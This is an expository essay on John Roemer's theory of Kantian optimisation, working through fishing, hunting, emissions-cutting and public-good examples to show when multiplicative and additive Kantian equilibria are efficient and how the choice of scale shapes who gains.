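In Roemer's fishing economy, n fishers with a total effort of E catch G(E) fish, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Each keeps their catch, so fisher i gets the fraction Eᵢ/E of the fish. Whether they fish the right amount depends on how two quantities compare. The lake's marginal product, G′(E), is the number of fish that one more unit of effort adds to the total catch. A fisher's cost of effort, cᵢ, is the number of fish that would just make up for one more unit of that fisher's work. (Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution.)

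If every fisher does some work, the outcome is efficient when each fisher's marginal cost of effort, cᵢ, equals the marginal product, G′(E). If a fisher's cost is above the marginal product, working a little less would save more effort than the lost fish are worth. If it is below, working a little more would bring in fish worth more than the extra effort.

Nash optimisers stop at a different point. Each works until

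cᵢ = (Eᵢ/E) × G′(E) + (1 − Eᵢ/E) × G(E)/E.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the marginal product and the average catch per unit of effort, G(E)/E. A fisher who adds a unit of effort gets the average catch from it. The extra unit also lowers the catch on every unit already in use, but the fisher bears only the loss on their own units. Since the average catch is higher than the marginal product, everyone fishes too much unless there is only one fisher.

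In the two-person lake, fisher 1's best response satisfies 3E₁ + E₂ = 12 and fisher 2's satisfies E₁ + 4E₂ = 12, so the Nash efforts are about 3.27 and 2.18. The average catch is 6.55 fish per unit of effort, but one more unit would add only 1.09 fish to the total. Fisher 1 would give up about 3.27 fish to avoid the last unit of effort, and fisher 2 would give up about 4.36.

### Why the result is efficient

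If everyone multiplies their effort by r, nobody's share of the catch changes, so fisher i gets (Eᵢ/E) × G(rE). As r rises slightly above 1, total effort grows at the rate E and the total catch at the rate G′(E) × E. Fisher i gets the fraction Eᵢ/E of the extra fish and does Eᵢ of the extra work. Measured in fish, the fisher's net gain grows at the rate

(Eᵢ/E) × G′(E) × E − cᵢEᵢ = Eᵢ × (G′(E) − cᵢ).

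At a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium this must be zero, or the fisher would want everyone to work a little more or less. If Eᵢ is positive, then cᵢ = G′(E), which is the condition for efficiency. This condition is sufficient because Roemer assumes that returns to fishing diminish and that preferences have the usual curvature. Conversely, if an outcome is efficient and every fisher works and keeps their catch, nobody wants to rescale everyone's effort.

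For the two fishers, the conditions are 12 − 2E = E₁ and 12 − 2E = 2E₂. The solution is E₁ = 3 and E₂ = 1.5, where the marginal product and both fishers' marginal costs of effort equal 3.

| | Effort of fisher 1 | Effort of fisher 2 | Payoff of fisher 1 | Payoff of fisher 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3.27 | 2.18 | 16.07 | 9.52 | 25.59 |
| Multiplicative Kantian | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 9 | 27 |

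Roemer also proves more generally that in any strictly monotone game, a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium with positive actions is efficient within the game. The proof is the same as for simple Kantian equilibrium, except that it uses the fisher whose effort in the supposed improvement is the smallest multiple of its equilibrium level, instead of the crew with the smallest catch. That fisher would gain if the others cut back to the same multiple, but no fisher gains when everyone's equilibrium effort is multiplied by the same factor.

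The result for the fishing economy is stronger than the one for the game, because fishers in the economy may divide the total catch in any way, while in the game each keeps their own. Suppose that fisher 1 has the lake alone and puts in 4 units, for a payoff of 24, while fisher 2 gets nothing. This is efficient in the game, because 24 is the most fisher 1 can get there, but it is not efficient in the economy. If the two put in 3 and 1.5 units and fisher 1 took 29.5 of the 33.75 fish, both would be better off, with payoffs of 25 and 2. No such redistribution can improve on the multiplicative equilibrium for both fishers.

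### The fisher who loses

Fisher 2 is still worse off at the Kantian equilibrium (9) than at the Nash equilibrium (9.52), so an efficient outcome need not be a Pareto improvement on the outcome it replaces.

The loss occurs because the fishers cut back by different percentages in moving from one equilibrium to the other, fisher 1 by about 8 percent and fisher 2 by about 31 percent. Starting from the Nash efforts, fisher 1 would like a common cut of 15 percent and fisher 2 would like one of 21 percent. If both cut back by 15 percent, both would gain, with payoffs of about 16.6 and 10.2, although the total would be slightly below 27. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, a 2016 paper that uses the fishing game, objects that Roemer's equilibrium depends on the status quo and on the rule for changing actions.

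Payoffs are measured in fish, so an outcome is efficient only if the total payoff is as large as possible, which requires efforts of 3 and 1.5. If each fisher keeps their own catch, an efficient outcome gives fisher 2 no more than 9. Fisher 1 could compensate fisher 2 by handing over some fish, and any gift between about 0.52 and 1.93 fish would leave both better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

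The same thing can happen when people pay for something they all enjoy. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) models two people with different incomes who each keep part of their money and give the rest to a public good, such as a park. Each person's payoff is the logarithm of the total spent on the park plus the logarithm of the money they keep, so each wants the product of those two amounts to be as large as possible. In the multiplicative equilibrium, each gives half of their income. The richer person always gains from the switch from the Nash equilibrium to this one, but Sloev and Lianos prove that the poorer person gains only if the richer person's income is less than 5/4 of the poorer person's.

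Suppose the incomes are 4 and 6. At the Nash equilibrium, the park gets 3.33, and each person keeps 3.33 because the poorer one gives much less. The product is 11.1 for both. If each gives half, the park gets 5. The poorer person then keeps only 2 and has a product of 10, while the richer person keeps 3 and has a product of 15. The poorer person is worse off under the Kantian rule because it ends the free riding they did at the equilibrium.

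A gift beforehand solves the problem here. If the richer person gives the poorer person 0.5, their incomes become 5.5 and 4.5. The Nash outcome stays the same, because the poorer person contributes 0.5 more and the richer person 0.5 less. If each instead contributes half their income, the products are 11.25 for the poorer person and 13.75 for the richer, so both do better than in the Nash outcome. Sloev and Lianos show that a transfer like this works when inequality is only slightly above the threshold, but they leave the general conditions open.

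They also assume that people can bind themselves to the rule. On the lake, both fishers would be tempted to break it. If fisher 1 keeps to 3 units, fisher 2 can raise their own payoff from 9 to about 10.1 by putting in 2.25 units instead of 1.5. If fisher 2 keeps to 1.5 units, fisher 1 can gain about 0.4 by putting in 3.5 units.

### Equilibria at zero

The efficiency result holds only if everyone does some work. If nobody fishes, multiplying everyone's effort by any number leaves it at zero, so nobody gains from rescaling. Zero effort is therefore always a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, even though every fisher would be better off at efforts of 3 and 1.5. In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026), two Kantian players who contribute to a public good have two symmetric equilibria, one where they contribute nothing and one that is efficient.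 Sloev and Lianos assume that the players pick the efficient one.

An outcome can pass the Kantian test and still be inefficient if even one person puts in no effort. When fisher 1 puts in 4 units and fisher 2 none, fisher 1 has the best possible payoff from fishing alone and doesn't want to rescale. Fisher 2 gets nothing under any rescaling and so has no preference. The outcome therefore passes the test, but as the division of the 33.75 fish showed, it is not efficient in the economy. The efficiency proof does not apply here because its last step divides by each fisher's effort, and fisher 2's effort is zero. The rule can thus exclude a person who starts with no part in the activity.

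### A hunting party

Many early hunting societies, according to the anthropologists on whom Roemer relies, divided the catch more or less equally. Every hunter in a party of n then gets G(E)/n, so each benefits when others work harder. A hunter who works one more unit alone receives only 1/n of the extra meat. Nash optimisers therefore stop when

cᵢ = G′(E)/n,

which means that they hunt too little. Roemer describes a hunter who is tempted to take a nap under a bush. The nap costs the party the whole of the lost catch, but the hunter loses only an equal share of it.

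If the two fishers hunt instead, with the same yields and costs, their Nash efforts are 2.4 and 1.2. One more unit of effort would add 4.8 to the catch but cost either hunter only 2.4. Their payoffs are 12.24 and 13.68. Now the hunter who finds the work harder does better, because he or she works half as much for the same amount of meat.

Multiplying everyone's effort doesn't fully solve this problem. If everyone works 1 percent longer, a hunter who already works long hours does more of the extra work but gets the same share of the extra meat. The condition for a multiplicative equilibrium becomes

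cᵢ = G′(E) × (average effort)/Eᵢ.

This is the efficiency condition only for someone who works exactly the average amount. Efficiency would require hunters who work more than average to work even more, and those who work less than average to work even less. In the example, the efforts are about 2.62 and 1.85, and one more unit of effort would add 3.07 to the catch. That unit would cost hunter 1 about 2.62 and hunter 2 about 3.70, so hunter 1 should work more and hunter 2 less. Both have a payoff of 13.40. If their efforts were 3 and 1.5 and hunter 1 took 17.95 of the 33.75 units of meat, their payoffs would rise to 13.45 and 13.55.

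Hunters can fix the problem if each asks whether they would like everyone to change their hunting time by the same amount. Someone who would like a two-hour nap asks whether they would like everyone to take one. In an additive Kantian equilibrium, no player would like to add the same amount to everyone's action, or subtract the same amount from it. If all n hunters work one more unit, the catch rises by n × G′(E), and each hunter's equal share rises by G′(E). The extra unit costs hunter i cᵢ, so nobody wants a common change when cᵢ = G′(E) for every hunter, which is the condition for efficiency.

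In the example, the hunters again put in 3 and 1.5 units of effort. Their payoffs are 12.38 and 14.63, so both do better than at the Nash equilibrium. Zero effort is no longer an equilibrium, because each would like both of them to start working.

The additive rule would be inefficient on the lake, where people keep what they catch. If everyone fished one more hour, the share of the catch going to those who fish least would rise, so the change would also redistribute fish. Each Kantian rule gives an efficient outcome when the change people imagine leaves everyone's share unchanged.

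### Which ways of sharing can work

Proportional and equal sharing are the two ends of a family of rules. Suppose that every person gets a credit of β units of effort, and the group divides the output in proportion to effort plus credit:

share of person i = (Eᵢ + β)/(E + nβ), where β ≥ 0.

With no credit, people receive output in proportion to effort, as on the lake. As the credit grows, differences in effort matter less and the shares approach equality. Roemer proves that each of these sharing rules has a matching Kantian rule under which every equilibrium with positive efforts is efficient. With this Kantian rule, each person asks whether they would like everyone's effort plus the credit β to be multiplied by a common factor r, so that an effort of Eᵢ becomes rEᵢ + (r − 1)β.

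The proof is the same as for the lake. Multiplying everyone's effort plus credit by the same factor r leaves the shares unchanged. As r rises above 1, person i's output grows at the rate G′(E) × (Eᵢ + β) and their work grows at the rate Eᵢ + β, so nobody wants a change when cᵢ = G′(E) for every person i. If β is very large, a factor r close to 1 adds almost the same amount of effort for everyone, which is why the additive rule goes with equal sharing.

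Every rule in the family pays out part of the output in proportion to effort and divides the rest equally. The proportional part is E/(E + nβ) of the total. The two-person example has efforts of 3 and 1.5 under all the rules, but the payoffs differ:

| Part of the catch shared in proportion to effort | Credit β | Payoff of person 1 | Payoff of person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| Four fifths | 0.5625 | 16.88 | 10.13 |
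| Half | 2.25 | 15.19 | 11.81 |
| None (equal shares) | unlimited | 12.38 | 14.63 |

If the fishers divide a fifth of the catch equally, both do better than at the lake's Nash equilibrium, where they got 16.07 and 9.52. Such a rule is easy to choose here because the efficient efforts do not depend on who gets the fish. When they do depend on that, as Roemer notes, a group that wants to divide exactly half of the catch equally must work out the equilibrium before it can know which β to use.

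The other half of the theorem is that no other sharing rules can be efficient in all economies of this kind, whichever Kantian rule people use. This depends on what counts as a sharing rule. In *Kantian optimization*, Roemer (2012) allowed shares to depend on the production function G as well as on efforts, and found more rules that work. Under one of them, two hunters split the catch equally, and then the one who worked less pays the other hunter half of what a lone hunter could catch with the difference between their efforts. If both work an hour longer, this difference stays the same, so the payment doesn't affect what either hunter gains from the change.

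With the numbers used here, that rule gives payoffs of 20.25 and 6.75, which are outside the range in the table. In 2012, Roemer only conjectured that his list was complete for every Kantian rule. The 2018 version of the theorem defines shares as functions of efforts alone, which excludes the extra rules. It also sets aside negative credits, which give harder workers more than a proportional share. Rules with negative credits can also be efficient, but they may have no equilibrium.

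Roemer takes the theorem to support the view that Kantian optimisation is the right way to think about morality, because proportional and equal sharing are the classical ideas of fair division. The theorem gives this view only limited support, because the family is singled out by the fact that common changes leave the shares unchanged, and nothing in the proof concerns fairness. The family also contains outcomes as different as (18, 9) and (12.38, 14.63), and someone still has to choose between them. The choice also depends on the scale in which people measure effort. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that counting only effort above suitable minimums can turn any interior efficient outcome into a multiplicative equilibrium.

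By contrast, Roemer states in the 2012 paper that no sharing rule makes Nash optimisers behave efficiently in all economies with a finite number of people. With two people, each chooses efficiently only if they receive everything their extra effort adds to the catch, so the group would have to hand out two fish for every extra one caught. Fixed deductions could make up the shortfall only if one person's effort always added the same amount whatever the other did, which is false when returns diminish. In an economy with so many people that nobody affects prices, ordinary market pay avoids the problem.

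### The proportional solution

Economists studied the kind of outcome reached on the lake before the Kantian idea appeared. The economist Joaquim Silvestre asked whether an economy could divide its product in proportion to labour, as a socialist ideal requires, and also be efficient. According to Roemer, earlier mathematical economists sympathetic to socialism, such as Oscar Lange and Michio Morishima, had not raised the question. In 1993, Roemer and Silvestre proved that such allocations exist in economies much more general than the lake example, and called them proportional solutions.

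*Public Ownership*, a working paper on the subject, considers what it would mean for people to own something like a lake in common while each owns their own labour. It sets out three aims besides efficiency:

- an equal division of the benefits of public ownership;
- equal returns to everyone's private inputs, such as labour;
- a gain for everybody when the common asset improves.

In general, only one of these is compatible with efficiency. The proportional solution achieves equal returns, and the paper recommends it after comparing a publicly owned firm, a cooperative and a shared resource. Anyone who prefers the proportional solution must therefore accept that an improvement to the lake may make a fisher worse off.

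A few years later, Roemer noticed that nobody at a proportional solution would want to rescale everyone's effort. *Kantian Allocations* (Roemer 2006) turned this into a general definition, with the proportional solution as a special case. Silvestre had suggested the additive version in 2004. Roemer arrived at the simple Kantian equilibrium, which now seems the obvious starting point, some twenty years after the proportional solution, and he credits its formulation to a 2003 paper by Brekke and colleagues.

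Efficiency therefore came first and the Kantian interpretation afterwards, which matters for the evidence Roemer draws from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how small communities manage shared resources. She found that many of them avoid overuse without dividing the resource into private property. In the 2012 paper, Roemer reasons that if their allocations are efficient and each fisher keeps their catch, they must be multiplicative Kantian equilibria. This is correct, but the same mathematics applies to any community that reaches such an allocation, including one that does so through fines. Roemer acknowledges that Ostrom gives no evidence of Kantian thinking and that she attributes the results to monitoring and punishment.

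Roemer suspects that punishment does not fully explain this cooperation. He writes elsewhere that lobster fishers in Maine first put a warning note on the buoys of someone who set out too many nets, then sent a committee to visit, and finally destroyed the nets. If everyone were a Nash optimiser, the punishers would also need a threat of punishment, and so would those who punished them. Roemer finds it more likely that many members were committed to the arrangement and that the threats controlled a minority. That is plausible, but people can be committed to an agreed limit without imagining everyone's effort multiplied by the same factor.

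### Can a change in preferences do the same?

If both fishers maximise the sum of their payoffs, efforts of 3 and 1.5 are a Nash equilibrium. This is the Kantian outcome, although Roemer says that maximising the sum gives that outcome only when players are alike. It works here because both payoffs are measured in fish, so a fish is worth the same to each fisher. If we double the numbers for fisher 2's payoffs, fisher 2 still ranks all the outcomes as before, so the multiplicative equilibrium does not change. But fishers who maximise the new sum would choose efforts of 1.6 and 2.4, which is inefficient. In general, whoever designs the altered preferences has to know the right outcome beforehand and adjust the numbers to produce it.

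Roemer concludes that we can decentralise cooperation by changing how people optimise, but not by changing their preferences. To check whether the current efforts are an equilibrium, a Kantian fisher needs to know only the lake's productivity, the total effort and their own preferences. Someone who maximises total utility also needs to know the others' preferences.

One limitation of the Kantian rule is that Kantian equilibria stay the same if people also care about the welfare of society as a whole. Roemer, who proved this in 2012, calls it "apparently a disturbing result". At an equilibrium, a small common change in effort has no first-order effect on anyone's own payoff, so it cannot improve a measure of overall welfare built from those payoffs either. If fisher 1 felt sorry for fisher 2, the two would still end up with 18 and 9. To act on that concern, they would have to change how they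 share the fish.

### A recommendation for fishing communities

In 2012, Roemer described his analysis as positive rather than normative, and suggested that small societies discover their multiplicative equilibria. By 2018, he was more cautious and did not claim that any society had discovered the multiplicative or additive versions. He still thought the simple Kantian question was natural, but not these two versions. He now saw the approach as "prescriptive", meaning that if people find the symmetry of these rules fair, one may recommend the resulting allocation to a fishing community.

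Finding an equilibrium is much harder than checking one, so the person making the recommendation would have to know the fishers' preferences. Roemer's 2012 paper describes a process that might find one. Each person works out which change they would most like everyone to make, then makes that change themselves. In the hunting example, starting from the Nash efforts of 2.4 and 1.2, hunter 1 would like everyone to add 0.48 units and hunter 2 would like everyone to add 0.4. When each adds their own preferred amount, their efforts become 2.88 and 1.6. Each later round closes a little more than a quarter of the remaining gap to 3 and 1.5.

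Roemer proved that the process converges for two hunters with payoffs of this form, but he does not expect it to work in every game. Before reaching equilibrium, the hunters also make different changes, although each imagines everyone making the same one. He points out that the usual account of how people reach a Nash equilibrium has a similar flaw, since each player assumes that the others will not change their strategies while they are adjusting too.

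A community can also reach the proportional solution without Kantian reasoning. Yamada and Yoshihara (2004), in *A Mechanism Design for a Solution to the Tragedy of Commons*, construct a scheme in which people choose their working time and report their skill, truthfully or not. The proportional solution results even if everyone is a Nash optimiser, and no group can gain by deviating together. The scheme requires more than a sharing rule based on effort, because it also uses the skill reports and somebody has to run it.

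## Two countries cutting emissions: what counts as doing the same?

Suppose two countries are cutting their carbon emissions, and each asks whether it would like both to do 10 percent more. That could mean cutting 10 percent more tonnes or spending 10 percent more money on cuts. If each tonne costs more to remove than the last, spending 10 percent more increases the tonnes cut by less than 10 percent. A country may therefore welcome one of these changes and reject the other, so a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium depends on the variable used to measure "the same" change.

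The scale used to measure effort already mattered in the fishing and hunting examples. Multiplying an effort by a common factor is the same as adding a common amount to its logarithm, so a fisher who uses the multiplicative rule could equally be an additive Kantian who measures effort in logarithms.

### New names for old actions

Nash equilibrium does not depend on how we describe the actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A means cooperating for the row player and defecting for the column player, and B means the reverse. Mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium, because a player who considers switching alone compares the same two outcomes as before. But if both players choose the same action, one cooperates and the other defects. The column player wants both to choose A and the row player wants both to choose B, so the game no longer has a simple Kantian equilibrium.

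Itai Sher raised this objection in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium*, his contribution to the 2020 symposium on Roemer's book. He argued that preferences alone do not determine a Kantian equilibrium, and that the theory also needs a morally privileged way of measuring strategies. Roemer agreed that the outcome depends on how the actions are described, but he did not see this as merely a defect. He thought that people who cooperate have to identify the relevant symmetry in their situation, so the description of the actions is part of the model's moral content. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) summarises the exchange.

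Roemer's reply works well for the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody would seriously call cooperating and defecting the same behaviour. In the battle of the sexes, he had already carefully described the common action as "go to your own favourite". If it had been "go to the boxing match", the man would have wanted both players to take it and the woman would not. A good description can also help when people need to do different things. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer’s theory of cooperation*, argue that simple Kantian equilibrium works poorly when efficient cooperation requires dividing tasks. If a boat needs one person to row and one to steer, "everyone does their own job" works better than "everyone rows".

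This reply relies on whoever describes the game to decide which actions count as the same, though. Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, gives an example where the right description is less obvious. Two players each choose left, middle or right. Each gets 1 if both go left, or if one goes to the middle and the other goes right, and otherwise both get nothing. Someone who wants to do what everyone should do goes left, because it is the only action that gives both players 1 if both take it. They go left even if they are certain that the other player will toss a coin to choose between middle and right, in which case left gets them nothing and either alternative would get them 1/2 on average. If we swap the names "middle" and "right" for one player, both players get 1 whenever they choose actions with the same name, and someone following this rule has no reason to insist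 on left.

### Tonnes or money

Sloev and Lianos show that the problem also arises when both descriptions are natural. In their example, which they do not intend as a model of climate policy, country 1 cuts its emissions by q₁ units and country 2 by q₂. Each country benefits equally from every unit that either of them cuts, and pays only for its own. Its payoff is q₁ + q₂ − Cᵢ, where its spending is

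Cᵢ = kᵢ(e^qᵢ − 1), with k₁ = 1/5 and k₂ = 1/2.

Each unit of emissions cut costs more than the one before, and a cut of any given size costs two and a half times as much for country 2 as for country 1. A country that acts as a Nash optimiser cuts only until the last unit costs 1, which is what that unit is worth to that country alone.

Now suppose both countries are Kantian and count in tonnes. If both multiply their cuts by a factor slightly above 1, the benefit to each country grows at the rate q₁ + q₂, while country i's spending grows at the rate kᵢe^qᵢ × qᵢ. In equilibrium, the two rates are equal for each country.

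If the countries count in money instead, raising both countries' spending by a common factor increases country j's cut at the rate Cⱼ/(kⱼ + Cⱼ). Each country's benefit grows at the sum of the two countries' rates, and country i's cost grows at the rate Cᵢ. At equilibrium each country's benefit and cost grow at the same rate, so both countries spend the same amount, C. Solving 1/(0.2 + C) + 1/(0.5 + C) = 1 gives spending of about 1.66 each.

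| | Cut by country 1 | Cut by country 2 | Spending of country 1 | Spending of country 2 | Total cut | Payoff of country 1 | Payoff of country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Kantian, scaling tonnes | 2.15 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.88 | 3.71 | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Kantian, scaling money | 2.23 | 1.46 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 3.69 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

In both Kantian outcomes, the total cut is about 60 percent larger than at the Nash equilibrium, and both countries are better off. But country 2 gains only 0.03 when they count in tonnes, compared with 0.23 in money. Country 1 does better when they count in tonnes, because country 2, for which cutting is harder, then spends more than country 1.

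The equilibrium in tonnes is not an equilibrium in money, and vice versa. If the countries are at the equilibrium in tonnes and start to measure their efforts in money, country 1 would like both to spend more and country 2 would like both to spend less. At the equilibrium in money, country 2 would like both to cut more tonnes and country 1 would like both to cut fewer.

Neither outcome cuts emissions as cheaply as possible. When the countries count in tonnes, the last unit cut costs country 1 about 1.72 and country 2 about 2.38, so shifting some of the cuts to country 1 would lower the total cost. Country 1 would want payment for this, but the game doesn't allow payments. Without them, no change can help one country without hurting the other, so both Kantian outcomes are efficient within the game.

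### How the scale enters the calculation

At a multiplicative equilibrium with positive actions, a small common change has no first-order effect on any player's payoff. For every player i,

the sum over all players j of (∂uᵢ/∂qⱼ) × wⱼ = 0,

where the weight wⱼ is the rate at which player j's action grows when everyone scales up. If people count in the original units, wⱼ is simply qⱼ. If they count in some other variable zⱼ = fⱼ(qⱼ), which rises with qⱼ and is zero when qⱼ is zero, Sloev and Lianos show that the weight becomes fⱼ(qⱼ)/fⱼ′(qⱼ).

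When the countries count in money, country j's weight is 1 − e^(−qⱼ). At the outcome for tonnes, the weights are 2.15 for country 1 and 1.56 for country 2 in tonnes, and about 0.88 and 0.79 in money. Only their ratio matters, and it falls from about 1.4 to 1.1. So if both countries raise their tonnes by the same percentage, country 1 does much more of the extra cutting, while an equal percentage rise in spending divides it more evenly. Country 1 pays for its own part of the extra cutting and benefits from country 2's, so it prefers a common increase in spending to one in tonnes.

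Some changes of scale leave the equilibria unchanged. If spending were proportional to the square of the cut in both countries, cutting 10 percent more tonnes would always mean spending 21 percent more money, so a country that wanted one change would also want the other. The same holds for any other exponent, as long as both countries share it. The constant in front may differ between countries, so one can count in tonnes and the other in pounds. The scale also makes no difference to the condition if the countries are identical, cut by equal amounts and use the same new variable, because their weights are then equal. Many textbook dilemmas are symmetric, which may be why the problem is easy to miss.

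The additive rule is more sensitive to units. In the hunting party, everyone adding one efficiency unit of effort led to an efficient outcome. If hunters have different skills and everyone instead adds one hour, a skilled hunter contributes more efficiency units than an unskilled one but gets only an equal share of the extra meat. The outcome is inefficient, even though an hour seems the more natural unit.

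Under the multiplicative rule, the efficiency of equilibria with positive actions does not depend on the scale. A new scale that rises with the old one does not change whether other people's actions help or harm a player, so the game remains monotone and Roemer's efficiency theorem still applies. The scale does affect which efficient outcome people reach.

### Any efficient outcome can pass the test

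A suitable choice of scale can lead to any efficient outcome in which everyone does something. Sloev and Lianos prove this for monotone games with concave payoffs, meaning that returns diminish along any straight path. They use a simple scale that counts only what each player does above their own floor. If country 1's floor is one unit and it cuts three, then "10 percent more" means another 0.2 units.

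With two players, the proof is geometric. The horizontal axis shows country 1's cut and the vertical axis shows country 2's. Each country has an indifference curve through every point, joining the outcomes it likes equally well. At an efficient point, the two curves touch without crossing, so they have the same tangent line. If they crossed, both countries could gain by moving into the space between them.

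When both countries multiply their cuts by a common factor, the outcome moves along a straight line from the origin. If this line is also the shared tangent, a small move along it has no first-order effect on either payoff, and concavity rules out a gain from a larger move. The point is then a multiplicative equilibrium. The tangent usually misses the origin, but setting floors in effect moves the origin. Any floors that lie on the tangent, below the efficient point, make that point an equilibrium.

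Such floors always exist because the tangent slopes upwards. At an efficient point, each country would lose by cutting more on its own and would gain if the other did so, so a change leaves its payoff the same only if both cut more or both cut less. With more than two players, the proof needs a direction in which everyone does more and nobody's payoff changes to first order. Sloev and Lianos get the signs of the effects wrong at this step, but their conclusion is correct because the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices guarantees that such a direction exists.

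Suppose the two countries want the largest possible total payoff. Each should then cut until its last unit costs 2, the benefit of that unit to both countries combined. The cuts are then about 2.30 and 1.39. If both countries cut one more unit from there, each would gain a benefit of 2 at a cost of 2, so the tangent at that point runs at 45 degrees. A floor of 0.92 for country 1 and none for country 2 gives this outcome. Each country then counts 1.39 units above its floor, and neither would want both to scale that number up or down. Their payoffs are 1.89 and 2.19, each 0.39 higher than in the Nash equilibrium. Using the Nash cuts as the floors gives the same outcome. Sloev and Lianos show separately that counting from the Nash level can also protect Kantians from free riders.

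The theorem also applies to outcomes that are clearly unfair. If country 1 has no floor and country 2 must cut 2.13 units before its effort starts to count, cuts of 1.79 and 2.48 are an equilibrium. The payoffs are 3.28 for country 1 and −1.22 for country 2, which would have been much better off at the Nash equilibrium. This outcome is still efficient, because any change that helped country 2 would make country 1 worse off.

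Sloev and Lianos conclude that efficiency and fairness are separate questions. People can first decide which efficient outcome is fair, perhaps the one with the largest total or the one that is best for the worst off, and then set floors that lead to it. This resembles the second welfare theorem in economics, by which a competitive market can reach any efficient allocation if the government redistributes wealth beforehand and certain other conditions hold. Sloev and Lianos add that people often find it easier to agree on minimum standards than on final shares, so a legitimate political process could produce the floors.

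The floors therefore determine who gets what, which is another reason to doubt that Kantian reasoning includes a view of fairness. Whoever sets the floors also needs to know the countries' payoffs near the target, and someone who knew those payoffs could recommend the target directly.

The freedom to choose floors also makes the theory harder to test. Sloev and Lianos suggest that firms in different countries may invest different amounts in protecting the environment because they count from different starting points, not because some are less moral. That may be so, but any efficient outcome of this kind is consistent with some set of floors, so an observer who wants evidence of Kantian behaviour has to identify the floors without inferring them from the outcome.

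### A Kantian who picks the scale for gain

The two countries disagree about which scale to use, but both use the same one. A player who could choose the scale alone might use that choice to gain an advantage. *Moral Geometry* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies a Kantian who faces a Nash optimiser. Before they play, the Kantian publicly and irrevocably announces the scale in which the Kantian will count both players' actions. The announcement doesn't change the Nash optimiser's payoffs or options, but it changes how the Kantian behaves, and the Nash optimiser knows this and responds.

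In one of their examples, two firms decide how much of the same good to produce. Each earns (10 − total output) × its own output. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 3.33 and earns 11.11. A Kantian firm that counts in ordinary units wants a total output of 5, which maximises joint profit. Its rival responds by producing 5 minus half of the Kantian's output, so the total exceeds 5 unless the Kantian produces nothing. The Kantian therefore leaves the market, and its rival becomes a monopolist.

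The Kantian firm can avoid this by choosing a scale in which a common change moves its own output a lot and its rival's output hardly at all. To produce 3.23, it needs a scale in which its rival's output changes by only about 4 percent as much as its own, in percentage terms. It then earns 10.94. By choosing more extreme scales, it can earn as close to 11.11 as it likes, but always less than 11.11.

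The results are better for the Kantian when the firms sell slightly different products and choose prices. In the example, a firm's sales are 10 minus its own price plus half of its rival's price. Both firms charge 6.67 at the Nash equilibrium and earn 44.44. A Kantian firm that counts in ordinary units charges 8.57 and earns only 42.86, because its rival undercuts it. With a suitable scale, it charges 7.14 and earns 44.64, as much as it would if it could set its price first and let its rival respond. (Its rival, which charges 6.79, earns even more, about 46.05.)

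The difference comes from how the rival reacts. As long as the scale rises with the action, a Kantian always shows restraint compared with a Nash optimiser. When firms choose prices, restraint means charging more, and the rival then charges more too. If they choose quantities instead, it means producing less, and the rival produces more. In that case, a firm that could move first would want to produce more than the Nash amount, which a Kantian would not do under any increasing scale.

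Sloev and Lianos establish that the Kantian would not want to move away from these outcomes through small common changes, but they leave open whether it would want to make larger ones. The outcomes also depend on the rival believing the announcement. Even then, it is doubtful whether such a firm is still acting morally. In the quantity example, the firm does better the less its scale takes account of the other firm's output, until it behaves almost like a Nash optimiser. If Roemer is right that people should find the relevant symmetry in the situation, they cannot choose it for what it earns them.

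### A rich and a poor contributor

People's interests can also conflict over the choice of scale when nobody is trying to exploit it. In the model of the park, each person wants to maximize the product of the park's budget and the money they keep. Sloev and Lianos compare two ways for contributors to do the same. They could scale their gifts to the park, or they could scale the money they keep for private consumption.

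Suppose the incomes are 2 and 4. If they scale gifts, each gives half of their income. If they scale consumption, several outcomes are possible, and the table shows the one in which they consume equal amounts.

| | Gift of poorer person | Gift of richer person | Park's budget | Product for poorer person | Product for richer person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Scaling gifts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
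| Scaling consumption, equal amounts | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Scaling gifts makes the poorer person worse off than at the Nash equilibrium, consistent with the threshold of 5/4. To derive this threshold, let e₁ be the poorer person's income and S the total income. If both give something at the Nash equilibrium, the park gets S/3 and each person keeps S/3, so each has a product of S²/9. If each gives half of their income, the poorer person has a product of (S/2) × (e₁/2) = e₁S/4. This is larger than S²/9 only if e₁ is more than 4/9 of S, which means that the richer person's income is less than 5/4 of the poorer person's. If the richer person has more than twice as much as the poorer one, the poorer one gives nothing at the Nash equilibrium and also loses by switching to the rule.

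The two people disagree about the scale. The poorer one prefers equal consumption (4.5) to the Nash outcome (4) and the Nash outcome to scaling gifts (3). The richer one prefers scaling gifts (6) to equal consumption (4.5). Both can honestly say that they want everyone to do the same. Sloev and Lianos describe their disagreement as a conflict between solidarity in burdens and solidarity in outcomes.

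Even if both people agree to scale consumption, that doesn't settle how much each should consume. When everyone's consumption changes by the same factor, each person's private gain or loss in percentage terms is the same, however much they were consuming. Both therefore agree on the best factor, and neither wants a change when their consumption adds up to half of their total income. With incomes of 2 and 4, any division of 3 between them is an equilibrium, provided that the poorer person keeps no more than 2. Both do better than at the Nash equilibrium if the poorer person keeps between 1.33 and 1.67. The outcome from scaling gifts, in which they keep 1 and 2, is also one of these equilibria, so either rule can be used to justify it.

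Sloev and Lianos suggest, without modelling it formally, that people who expect to quarrel over the division may settle for scaling gifts, which has only one equilibrium with positive gifts, even if scaling consumption could be fairer. They add that a poorer person who expects that choice may refuse to cooperate at all.

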